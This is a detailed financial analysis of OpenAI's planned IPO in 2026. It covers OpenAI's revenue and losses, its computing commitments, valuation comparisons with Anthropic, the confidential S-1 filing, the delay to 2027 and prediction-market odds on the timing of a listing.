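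Under the same assumption, index funds would buy $6 billion of shares after a $60 billion OpenAI IPO. That would help the underwriters but leave 90% of the shares for other buyers. The funds would also have to buy more as lock-ups ended and the float grew, which would absorb some of the new supply. But they would pay for most of these purchases by selling small amounts of every other company in the index, so fast entry would redirect existing money more than it would add new money to the market.

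Early entry to an index does not guarantee a high price either. The 15-day rule would have let SpaceX join the Nasdaq-100 in early July, but its shares fell below $135 on 15 July. When traders know that index funds will buy a stock, they can buy it first and sell it to the funds, which may leave the price no higher afterwards.

OpenAI would benefit from the new Nasdaq rule only if it listed on that exchange. The S&P 500, which the largest US funds track, requires a record of profits, a rule that kept SpaceX out and would also exclude OpenAI for as long as it made losses. OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until 2030, while Rolfes reported that Anthropic had already broken even in the second quarter of 2026. If that continued, Anthropic could qualify for the S&P 500 years before OpenAI, and funds that track the index would have to buy Anthropic's shares but not OpenAI's.

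## Whether OpenAI's finances could support a listing

In April and May 2026, people inside and outside OpenAI disagreed about whether it needed public investors' money and whether its business justified a price of $852 billion. Its revenue was growing quickly, but it was spending more than $2 for every dollar it earned. Figures published since then suggest that OpenAI would need much more outside money by about the end of 2028, but not that it had to list in 2026 to get it.

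### The disagreement inside OpenAI

On 5 April The Information reported that Altman wanted to list as soon as the fourth quarter, although OpenAI would spend more than $200 billion before generating cash. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* reports that Friar had suggested internally that the company might not be ready that year. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, she pointed to unfinished organisational work and questioned whether OpenAI needed so many AI servers and whether its slowing revenue growth could pay for them. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* reports that she was absent from some important discussions about infrastructure and capital.

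The report of Friar's doubts came from a source who had spoken to her, and Reuters could not verify it. On 27 April, Altman and Friar issued a joint statement calling reports of friction over computing spending "ridiculous". *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook note published the next day, argued that a report that draws such a denial is usually close to accurate. That reasoning is weak, because executives would deny a false report too. Friar's call in Dublin for predictable results before a listing is better evidence, because OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026.

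Rolfes thought mid- to late 2027 was a more realistic time for an IPO than the fourth quarter of 2026, because investors would want to see several more good quarters. In May the business news site Quartz argued that OpenAI's spending plans required public markets even after the largest private round on record. These views are compatible, since a company can need public investors' money before it is ready to go public.

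### Revenue and losses

The annual figures below come from audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026), who says in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times verified them. The quarterly figures, from Rolfes and from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), are adjusted to exclude the cost of paying employees in shares, so they look better than the annual ones.

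| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $7.0 billion (adjusted) | $1.22 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | $1.50 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $1.09 |

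*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports a third-quarter loss of about $13.5 billion, including employees' shares.

Three very different figures for OpenAI's 2025 finances are in circulation. The net loss of $38.5 billion includes a non-cash charge of $41.6 billion for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants. The operating loss of $20.9 billion is a better measure of how far the business was from covering its costs. *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion*, a July PitchBook note (Rolfes, 2026), puts cash burn at only about $8 billion and attributes most of the difference from the operating loss to non-cash costs. Cash burn determines how soon a company needs new money, but investors still bear the cost of shares issued in place of cash.

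Estimates of OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its products, also differ. Rolfes puts it at 33% for 2025, against an internal target of 46%. The $7.5 billion cost of revenue in the accounts implies a margin of 43%. The two calculations may treat the cost of serving ChatGPT's free users differently. An S-1 would have to explain how OpenAI classifies that cost, and a ten-point difference in margin would substantially change any profit forecast.

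In its March announcement, OpenAI said it was generating $2 billion of revenue a month, a run rate of $24 billion a year. By the end of September, the run rate had reached about $50 billion. It was still at that level at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model.

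*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI's run rate combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, rather than simply multiplying a month's revenue by twelve. The $50 billion figure still fits OpenAI's other numbers. A quarter at that rate would bring in $12.5 billion, which would raise the total from the first three quarters to $34.9 billion, just under the $35 billion OpenAI now expects for 2026.

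OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $105 billion for 2027. To reach that from a run rate of $50 billion, monthly revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month that year, ending at a run rate of around $175 billion. OpenAI grew that fast between March and September, when its run rate doubled, but the forecast leaves little room for more months as slow as October and November.

### Why one plan cost $600 billion and another $1.4 trillion

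In January Nolan reported that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of data-centre spending by 2033. In February the company told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. Futurism described this as well under half of the original commitment, but the two totals could reflect almost the same plan, because the smaller one covers three fewer years and those would probably be the most expensive. If spending began in 2026 and rose by the same amount every year until it totalled $1.4 trillion in 2033, OpenAI would spend $583 billion of that by the end of 2030.

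They may also count different things, because a contract for future capacity is not the same as money spent. Rolfes's April note lists obligations of $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, $100 billion to Nvidia, $90 billion to AMD and $22 billion to CoreWeave. These add up to $1.25 trillion, but the note gives a total of more than $1.15 trillion, possibly because that total omits the $100 billion by which OpenAI had just expanded its Amazon contract. Rolfes acknowledges in a June note that some published commitments overlap.

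The timing of the payments is also unclear. Rolfes wrote in April that OpenAI would owe Oracle alone $60 billion a year from 2027, more than its projected net revenue of $53 billion for that year. According to the June note, OpenAI's committed computing costs for 2027 total $35 billion. The two figures cannot both be right, but OpenAI could cover either with revenue of $105 billion.

By July, OpenAI's planned spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 had grown again, to $856 billion, according to a presentation it prepared for a computing deal (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That is 43% more than the February target, though Stan cautions that the new figure may include kinds of infrastructure that the earlier one left out.

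### How much outside money OpenAI needed

Quartz compares spending plans with fundraising but leaves out revenue. In the July presentation, revenue rises from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If it grew at a steady rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, equal to most of the planned computing bill. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash over the same period, which is closer to the amount it would need from investors and lenders.

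OpenAI had about $25 billion of cash at the end of 2025, and the March round was to bring in another $122 billion, for a total of $147 billion. The table compares that total with three forecasts of OpenAI's cash burn.

| Forecast | Expected cash burn | Still to be raised |
|---|---|---|
| April report, until OpenAI generates cash | more than $200 billion | more than $53 billion |
| May projection, 2026–2030 | $305 billion | $158 billion |
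| July presentation, 2026–2030 | $278 billion | $131 billion |

A $60 billion IPO would have covered the smallest of these gaps and less than half of each of the other two. Nolan reported in January that the investment bank HSBC had estimated a shortfall of $207 billion by 2030. Subtracting the March round leaves $85 billion, which is within the same range.

Rolfes puts cumulative cash burn through 2030 much higher, at $665 billion, but that figure is probably total spending. The annual cash burn forecasts at the time were $25 billion for 2026, $57 billion for 2027 and $85 billion for 2028. Reaching $665 billion would have required OpenAI to burn almost $500 billion in 2029 and then generate cash in 2030.

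The case for listing rests on these gaps. Private investors could perhaps have supplied another $53 billion, but $131 billion is more than the largest private round ever raised. Friar told the Associated Press in April that it was good to have access to the public markets because they were "much bigger than the private markets", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). She also thought that SEC oversight and a public balance sheet would give OpenAI credibility. Similarly, Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* suggests that Anthropic's business customers might trust it more if they could read its accounts.

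None of this meant OpenAI had to list in 2026. Rolfes pointed out in July that no loan terms forced a listing, and that the March funding round alone would cover several years of cash burn at the rate then forecast for 2026, about $27 billion a year.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*. But it has lowered its 2027 forecast to $40 billion. The two-year total is $85 billion, only slightly more than the $82 billion it projected in February. OpenAI may therefore have originally planned some of the extra 2026 spending for 2027, although the lower 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling.

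A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet in early December. If all of that is cash, and OpenAI burns $40 billion in 2027 and the previously forecast $85 billion in 2028, it would have about $5 billion left at the end of 2028, so it would have to raise money well before then.

### How the price compared with revenue

Dividing the March valuation by the run rate at the time gives a revenue multiple:

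$852 billion ÷ $24 billion = 35.5

The table compares this with other companies. The figures for Anthropic and for Databricks, a private data software company, come from Rolfes. Those for the drug maker Eli Lilly and the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway come from a Deutsche Bank comparison reported by Outlook Business. Deutsche Bank calculated that a $1 trillion valuation would make OpenAI the world's 14th-largest listed company, ranked near Eli Lilly and Berkshire Hathaway, so the table lists both at $1 trillion for simplicity.

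| Company | Valuation | Annual revenue or run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 |
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 24.8 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Eli Lilly | $1 trillion (assumed) | $65 billion | 15.4 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | $1 trillion (assumed) | $370 billion | 2.7 |

Both listed companies are also very profitable. Eli Lilly earned about $21 billion in the year and Berkshire $67 billion.

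The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue multiples is partly due to accounting. When a customer buys an AI model through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps part of the payment. Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Rolfes estimates that the two multiples would be within a few points of each other if Anthropic's revenue were 30% lower. Anthropic's revenue would then be $32.9 billion and its multiple would be 29.3. But many of Anthropic's customers buy from it directly, so 30% is probably too large a reduction, and OpenAI was still more expensive relative to its revenue.

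By autumn, revenue growth had lowered OpenAI's valuation relative to its revenue. The March valuation was 21 times annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion (the quarter's revenue multiplied by four). Anthropic, which listed in November, had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Its market value was $1.4 trillion, according to the Financial Times as cited by Dina, which was also about 21 times annualized revenue. Forlini instead reports that the shares were trading 45% above their IPO price, which would mean a value of about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times annualized revenue.

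Even at equal multiples, an investor in OpenAI would be buying a business with much larger losses relative to revenue than Anthropic's. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, or 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's, measured the same way, was $1.35 per dollar.

### What OpenAI would have to earn in five years

Suppose an investor who paid the March price wanted a return of 10% a year. After five years, OpenAI would have to be worth $852 billion × 1.1⁵, or about $1.37 trillion. If its shares then sold for 25 times annual profit, a fairly generous price for a large, established company, OpenAI would need an annual profit of about $55 billion. The table shows, for various revenue multiples, how quickly revenue would have to grow from $24 billion and what share of it would have to be profit.

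| Revenue multiple in 2031 | Revenue needed | Growth per year | Profit margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $91 billion | 31% | 60% |
| 10 | $137 billion | 42% | 40% |
| 8 | $172 billion | 48% | 32% |
| 5 | $274 billion | 63% | 20% |

Eli Lilly's margin is about 32% and Berkshire's is 18%, so the last two rows are the realistic ones. The calculation assumes that OpenAI issues no new shares. If it issued 10% more without raising the value of each share, its revenue and profit would have to be 10% higher.

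OpenAI's own forecasts easily meet the revenue requirement. In February it projected more than $280 billion for 2030, and in July it projected $350 billion. According to Rolfes, the February forecast included $100 billion from advertising, an amount Google took around 17 years to reach. OpenAI expected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August the business was on track for only $1 billion a year. The advertising forecast already looks optimistic. Even without advertising, OpenAI would reach the $172 billion in the table if the rest of its February forecast came true.

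The profit margin is the harder requirement to meet. With a gross margin of 33%, a company that wants to keep 20% of revenue as profit can spend only 13% on research, sales, administration and tax. In 2025 OpenAI spent $26.5 billion on research, sales and administration, about twice its revenue. Much of that spending doesn't have to grow as fast as sales, but research on new models has so far required more computing each year. In Rolfes's model, OpenAI breaks even on cash with a gross margin of 54% at $30 billion of revenue, or 42% at $100 billion.

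OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but an agreement in April 2026 will help its finances by capping the total at $38 billion through 2030. Rolfes estimates that the cap will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. If the 20% applies to all revenue from 2026 onwards, OpenAI would reach the cap early in 2028 on its current forecasts and then keep the share it had been paying Microsoft. The companies have not disclosed what happens after 2030, which is when an investor in the March round would most need OpenAI to be profitable.

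Rolfes also calculated that for investors paying the $852 billion price to earn 10% a year, OpenAI would need free cash flow of $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030. That is far more than the $55 billion profit in the calculation above, largely because his model assumes that growth drops to 3% a year after 2030. A company that was still growing quickly would justify the price with less cash. His sales forecast was too pessimistic, though his doubts about margins have held up better. He extrapolated first-quarter results to revenue of $90 billion to $120 billion in 2030, a range that OpenAI now expects to reach in 2027.

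### What resale prices showed

Prices for existing OpenAI shares could show whether investors agreed with the March valuation, but private sellers do not have to publish them. OpenAI itself organised the best-known sales, including one in October 2025 at a valuation of nearly $500 billion. In July 2026, Rolfes reported that OpenAI planned to let employees sell shares at the March valuation.

The company sets the price in such a sale, called a tender offer, so the sale shows that some buyers will pay that price, but not that others would pay more. The proposed price was still a fairly demanding test, because employees usually sell common stock, which is typically worth less than the preferred stock sold in the March round. The price also implied that OpenAI's valuation had not risen since March, although the company hoped to list at $1 trillion.

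Small investors also wanted to invest in OpenAI. Stocktwits' *OpenAI IPO* reported in April that they were buying funds with stakes in large private technology companies. These funds hold shares in many companies, so their popularity is poor evidence of what people would pay for OpenAI alone. By late October PitchBook judged that the US resale market for shares in venture-backed companies had peaked. Resale demand therefore gave some support to the March price, but little to a price of $1 trillion.

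### Competition and the cost of disclosure

OpenAI was losing market share while it prepared to list. In *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, Olson (2026) wrote in April that Google's Gemini was taking consumers from ChatGPT and that Anthropic was putting pressure on OpenAI's business sales. According to Rolfes's June note, ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year, and its weekly users fell from a peak of 920 million in February to about 905 million. OpenAI had aimed for a billion by the end of 2025.

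OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% in about 18 months, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. These estimates draw on data from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, and PitchBook interpolated the 2026 figures. But the companies' own results also show Anthropic gaining on OpenAI, which it overtook in quarterly revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI's business sales have recovered somewhat since. The company told Forlini that the run rate of these sales had doubled in the third quarter, and its president said in November that businesses now supplied most of its revenue.

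After listing, OpenAI would have had to report these changes publicly every quarter. Its S-1 would also have had to state which computing commitments were binding and when they fell due. OpenAI had never had to reconcile those commitments in public. The filing would also have shown audited revenue alongside OpenAI's run-rate figures, which had already caused confusion. In October the company reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore.

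On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also unsettled investors. If OpenAI had been listed, its own shares would probably have fallen too, just as it was trying to raise money.

### The Musk verdict

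Until May, a buyer of OpenAI shares also had to consider the chance that a court would undo the company's restructuring. Musk had sued to do that and to remove Altman. Outlook Business put the claim at $150 billion, more than OpenAI raised in its March round. On 18 May a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

Rolfes called the lawsuit the last structural obstacle hanging over the restructuring. The verdict did not remove it completely, because the jury found only that Musk had filed his claims too late, and he said he would appeal. OpenAI would still have to describe the case in its S-1, but underwriters could now present it as a risk on appeal, which is much easier to explain to investors than a trial that might remove the company's chief executive and undo its legal form.

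Two days after the verdict, the press reported that OpenAI was about to file confidentially for an IPO. Outlook Business wrote that the verdict had sped up the discussions. It may well have affected the date, but a draft S-1 takes longer than two days to write, so OpenAI and its banks must have begun work while the case was still open.

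## The confidential filing of June 2026 and the move to 2027

On 20 May 2026, the press reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were helping OpenAI prepare a draft S-1, which it might submit within days. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed. Later that month, the press reported that the company would probably not list until 2027.

### From press reports to a filing

The May reports gave an earlier date than the fourth quarter, which the press had been naming since January. Rolfes writes that OpenAI had engaged banks and lawyers for a listing as early as September, with a working target of $1 trillion. OpenAI also held talks with Citigroup and JPMorgan about joining the two lead banks, according to a Bloomberg report that Stocktwits cites.

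Traders took the reports seriously. An article on Kalshi's news site gave their odds of an IPO as 60% before October, 81% before November and 88% before the end of the year. That left a 7% chance of an IPO in November or December and a 12% chance of none in 2026, so traders thought that if OpenAI had not listed by the end of October, it would probably not list that year.

The announcement of 8 June was less definite than the press reports. OpenAI wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had "recently submitted" the draft and was announcing this only because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided when to list. It said "it may be a while" because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company", but the filing let it list sooner if that turned out to be best.

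OpenAI did not name those things. ABC News reported that Altman published a separate statement the same day with three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth and give everyone a personal AGI. Such projects could cost a great deal before they earned anything, and private investors may tolerate that better than public ones, but Altman did not link the goals to the timing of an IPO.

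It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed first. Armani dates OpenAI's filing to around 22 May, ten days before Anthropic's, but that date comes from press reports that OpenAI was about to file. Rolfes uses 8 June, the day of the announcement. OpenAI said it had filed "recently", which fits either date. The order made little practical difference, because Anthropic took 171 days from its filing to its first trade, and at that pace OpenAI could have listed in late November even if it had filed on 8 June.

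### How the confidential route works

A company that files confidentially goes through five steps before its shares trade:

1. It submits a draft S-1, which the SEC does not publish.
2. SEC staff read the draft and send written comments, usually after about four weeks. They may ask the company to explain how it counts revenue, for example, or to describe a risk more fully. The company replies with a revised draft, and the two sides usually repeat this several times.
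3. Meanwhile, the company may sound out large investors in private "testing-the-waters" meetings. It can ask what they think of the business and roughly what they would pay, but it cannot take orders.
4. The company files the S-1 publicly, and its earlier drafts become public too. It must then wait at least 15 days before starting the roadshow.
5. After the roadshow, the SEC declares the S-1 effective, the company and its banks set the price, and trading normally starts the next day.

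The company can stop at any point. If it does so before the fourth step, the public normally never sees its accounts.

OpenAI had completed the first step by 8 June. It had not begun the third, pre-IPO meetings with investors, by late June, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Rolfes called the fourth, a public S-1, the strongest signal that OpenAI was speeding up. SpaceX took 23 days to go from its public S-1 to its first trade. At that pace, OpenAI would have had to publish its S-1 by about the first week of September to list by the end of that month. It had still not published one as of 25 November, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026).

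The drawbacks of filing early are small compared with its benefits. The SEC charges its registration fee, about $8 million on a $60 billion offering, only when the S-1 becomes public. The company must still pay lawyers and auditors, update the draft as its financial statements go out of date, and be careful about publicity. OpenAI made its announcement under Rule 135, which allows a short notice of a planned offering but forbids the company to name its underwriters.

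A company that has already answered the SEC's questions can list within weeks if the market improves, while one that has not filed may need several months. The filing also met one of the conditions for collecting Amazon's remaining $35 billion through a listing. A company unsure whether to list in 2026 or 2027 would therefore have had good reason to file in June. The filing showed that OpenAI was serious about an IPO but gave almost no indication of which year it would list.

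### Anthropic's filing and the advantage of listing first

Anthropic's announcement of 1 June was as short as OpenAI's. It described the filing as an option to go public, depending on "market conditions and other factors", but did not suggest that a listing might take a while. A week earlier, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg expected a listing as soon as the autumn. Without the new money, Anthropic's valuation was $900 billion, compared with $730 billion for OpenAI in March.

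At that point OpenAI was due to list in September and Anthropic about a month later. By July, Rolfes had Anthropic first in line.

Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, told Morningstar that the first company to list defines "the playing field," including which companies investors compare it with, which measures of success they use and how they value it. She said the second company must accept that framework or explain why it is different, but can learn from the first one's difficulties.

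Rolfes warned in April that OpenAI risked entering a market whose terms a competitor had set. In his July note, he wrote that Anthropic also faced a risk, because although no earlier listing would cap its price, none would support it either, and investors would judge all AI developers by its first weeks of trading.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which called the IPO the largest in history. That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX first raised, but less than the $85.7 billion SpaceX had received once its underwriters bought their extra shares.

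| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price | Change from $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | +17% |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | +11% |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first-day close, and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the prices for 24 November. The latest price is from *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026). None of these prices fits Forlini's report that the shares were trading 45% above their IPO price.

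Reports of Anthropic's value differ because they count different shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, evidently counted only the shares already issued. FutureSearch gives $1.28 trillion for those shares, but about $1.76 trillion including employees' options and other rights to shares, as private valuations usually do. With those rights included, the IPO price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above its May valuation.

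Listing first therefore went well for Anthropic, despite poor market conditions. According to Stan, US share indices fell to seven-month lows on the day of its debut because of worries about AI. Its prospectus also showed a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Investors evidently looked past the loss, which is mildly encouraging for OpenAI, whose 2025 net loss also included a large non-cash charge. But without such charges, Anthropic was close to breaking even, unlike OpenAI.

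### The choice reported on 25 June

On 25 June The New York Times, citing three people involved in the deliberations, reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to list. Its advisers had given executives a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. According to Babu's Reuters summary of the article, Altman replied that any change to the trillion-dollar valuation was a non-starter. Bloomberg reported the next day that OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027, after Anthropic's. OpenAI did not confirm a new date.

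Some reports made Altman's $1 trillion target look more ambitious than it was. Quartz (2026) and The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* compared it with the March pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which implies a 37% increase. The increase from the post-money valuation of $852 billion was 17%.

Accepting a lower valuation would also have had a small direct cost. To raise $60 billion at $852 billion instead of $1 trillion, OpenAI would have had to sell about another 0.9% of the company, which seems minor compared with a delay of several months or more.

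Altman may have cared more that a listing below $965 billion would have valued OpenAI publicly at less than its main rival's last private price. A lower price would also have affected the value of employees' shares and the price at which OpenAI could sell more stock later. These are guesses, since none of the reports gives his reasons for choosing that figure.

Rolfes argues that a company confident of getting $1 trillion would have listed, so by waiting OpenAI's managers revealed that they expected less. He then infers that public investors would have paid no more than the March price. The first step is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because investors could have been willing to pay $900 billion or $950 billion. OpenAI had not yet held private meetings with investors, so its advisers were estimating demand from other companies' shares and general market conditions. David Yakobovitch,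 whose firm owns OpenAI shares, told Morningstar that $1 trillion was "probably the toughest pill to swallow right now".

### The reported reasons for waiting

The advisers' best-known argument was the fall in SpaceX's shares, from a closing high of about $202 to $153 by 25 June. According to Quartz, they also pointed to volatile technology shares and doubted that small investors would buy OpenAI shares at the price the company wanted.

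SpaceX's shares were still 13% above their offer price that day, so investors who bought in the IPO had made money. The losses were among those who bought on the exchange in the first week. Such losses matter to OpenAI if they make small investors more cautious. The advisers' caution looked more justified in July, when SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price.

But SpaceX cannot have been the original reason for the delay. OpenAI wrote that a listing "may be a while" on 8 June, four days before SpaceX's first trade. Friar had favoured 2027 since October 2025 and, according to Rolfes, argued in the spring that OpenAI needed more time because of its spending commitments and the work of reporting as a listed company. SpaceX's fall may have settled the argument, as Rolfes thinks.

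Rolfes ranks three considerations above general market volatility, one of which is the comparison with Anthropic. An S-1 published in the autumn would have shown OpenAI's operating loss of nearly $21 billion for 2025 just as Anthropic was reporting its first operating profit. An S-1 published in 2027 would lead with OpenAI's 2026 results instead.

Those results may not look much better, except for the growth in revenue. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for the first nine months of 2026 were $28 billion, already more than in all of 2025, and that excludes the cost of paying employees in shares. The losses fell from $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to $1.25, but part of that improvement comes from excluding share-based pay. A prospectus also normally shows earlier years for comparison, so it would still include the 2025 loss.

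He also thought OpenAI needed time to decide how to describe its spending plans, which had changed sharply within months. This was a good reason not to publish exact figures in June, but the plans had changed again by July.

His remaining point, that OpenAI could wait because nothing forced it to list, doesn't explain why it wanted to wait. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled, which gave OpenAI a reason to wait for better figures.

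Babu also reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of security concerns, and that Altman had told staff the government would approve customers one by one during a preview period. This could have complicated an IPO, because OpenAI would have had to describe the risk to investors before it was clear how long the restrictions would last. None of the reports gives the restrictions as a reason for the delay.

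### What waiting cost, and SoftBank's fall

SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo on 26 June. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, called this the steepest drop since August 2024, while Quartz reported a fall of more than 12%, the largest in over three months. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also slipped, according to Dina.

A delay alone would not justify such a large fall. At the March price, SoftBank's OpenAI shares would be worth around $110 billion once it had paid all its instalments. For an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, receiving that value a year later makes it worth about $10 billion less today. S&P had valued SoftBank's whole portfolio at $320 billion in March, with debts equal to about a third of that, so the delay would have reduced the value of its net assets by roughly 5%.

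The rest of the fall probably reflects doubts about OpenAI's value and general weakness in technology shares. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona, gave Bloomberg another explanation. Shares in investment companies often trade at a discount to the value of the companies' holdings, partly because outsiders cannot check that value. An OpenAI IPO would have given much of SoftBank's portfolio a public price and could have narrowed that discount. News of a delay made this less likely soon.

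Rolfes thought the main drawback for OpenAI was losing control over its price. By mid-2027, he wrote, investors would compare it with Anthropic's daily share price instead of relying on OpenAI's own account of its prospects. He calculated that at Anthropic's private valuation of 20.5 times revenue, OpenAI would need a run rate of about $49 billion to be worth $1 trillion, which would mean nearly doubling its revenue within 12 to 18 months.

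OpenAI's run rate reached about $50 billion by the end of September, less than three months later. Anthropic's share price is also still consistent with a $1 trillion valuation for OpenAI. At $91.88 a share, and counting options, Anthropic was worth about $1.67 trillion on 4 December, or 24.6 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The same multiple of OpenAI's $40 billion gives about $980 billion. Investors would probably pay a lower multiple for OpenAI because of its losses, though the two companies count revenue differently, which supports a somewhat higher one. So far, having to follow Anthropic has not hurt OpenAI's price as much as Rolfes feared.

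### The odds from June to August

Traders had begun to expect a delay before The New York Times reported one. The table shows the odds of an OpenAI IPO by two deadlines. The May figures come from Kalshi's article, the June figures from Armani, and the August figures from a copy of Polymarket's page *OpenAI IPO by...?*.

| Date in 2026 | Kalshi, by 30 September | Polymarket, by 30 September | Kalshi, by 31 December | Polymarket, by 31 December |
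|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the reports of 20 May | 60% | – | 88% | – |
| 2 June | 59% | 39% | 86% | 71% |
| 24 June | 24% | 15% | 64% | 53% |
| 23 August | – | 1% | – | 18% |

Between the first two June dates, OpenAI announced its filing and the odds fell. They may have fallen because Kalshi's traders had misunderstood their contract. Kalshi's own article described it as a bet on when OpenAI would "officially announce its IPO plans". OpenAI officially announced on 8 June that it had filed, but a filing does not count under the contract's rules.

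The known prices do not suggest that many traders took the announcement for a confirmed IPO. If they had, the price should have jumped towards 99 cents on 8 June and dropped back when Kalshi did not pay. Octagon AI (2026), a prediction-market research site, reports that the odds of an official announcement before 1 November fell by 39 points to 43% on 10 June. They must have been about 82% before the fall, almost the same as the 81% in Kalshi's May article. The price could have jumped briefly on 8 or 9 June, but any jump had disappeared before the fall.

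Some Kalshi traders may have made a milder mistake, which is harder to rule out. They may have bought in May because they expected an announcement to be enough for a payment, then sold when it wasn't. This can explain only part of the fall in Kalshi's odds, because the odds also fell on Polymarket, where the contract clearly required OpenAI to sell shares. From 2 to 24 June, the odds of an IPO by the end of the year fell by 22 percentage points on Kalshi and 18 on Polymarket. For the September deadline, they fell by 35 and 24 points. If Polymarket's fall measures the effect of the news, traders correcting their mistake could account for roughly 4 points of Kalshi's fall for the year-end deadline and 11 for the September one.

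A remark by Altman more likely caused most of the fall. He had told staff that an IPO was likely "within the next year", and the press reported this on 10 June, the day of the 39-point drop. Octagon AI attributes the drop to his remark. According to Stocktwits, Altman also said that several things could speed up the process or slow it down. Only 204 of the 365 days from 10 June were in 2026, so someone who was sure that OpenAI would list within that period, but had no idea when, would have put the chance of a 2026 listing at 56%. Two weeks later, Polymarket's price was 53% and Kalshi's was 64%.

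The traders were also right about the order of the two listings. On 24 June, Polymarket gave Anthropic a 74% chance of listing by the end of the year, 21 points more than OpenAI. The traders' forecasts of the month were less reliable. Kalshi gave Anthropic a 60% chance of confirming an IPO by the end of September, while Polymarket gave it a 21% chance of trading by then.

Polymarket's odds of an OpenAI listing in 2026 fell by another 35 points between 24 June and 23 August, about twice as much as in the three weeks before the delay report. By then a September listing was almost impossible because OpenAI had no public S-1. A fourth-quarter listing was still feasible, but the company's statements suggested a later date. According to FutureSearch, Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff on 19 August that the company would be public in 2027, the year she had reportedly given her associates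 ten months earlier.

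## Private money instead of a listing, September to December 2026

OpenAI sold shares privately in the autumn of 2026 at about 47% above the March price. The best-supported total by early December was $11 billion, a little over a third of the $30 billion OpenAI had first sought. Some investors accepted the higher price, but they bought far fewer shares than OpenAI would probably sell in an IPO.

### "An ill-advised moment to go public"

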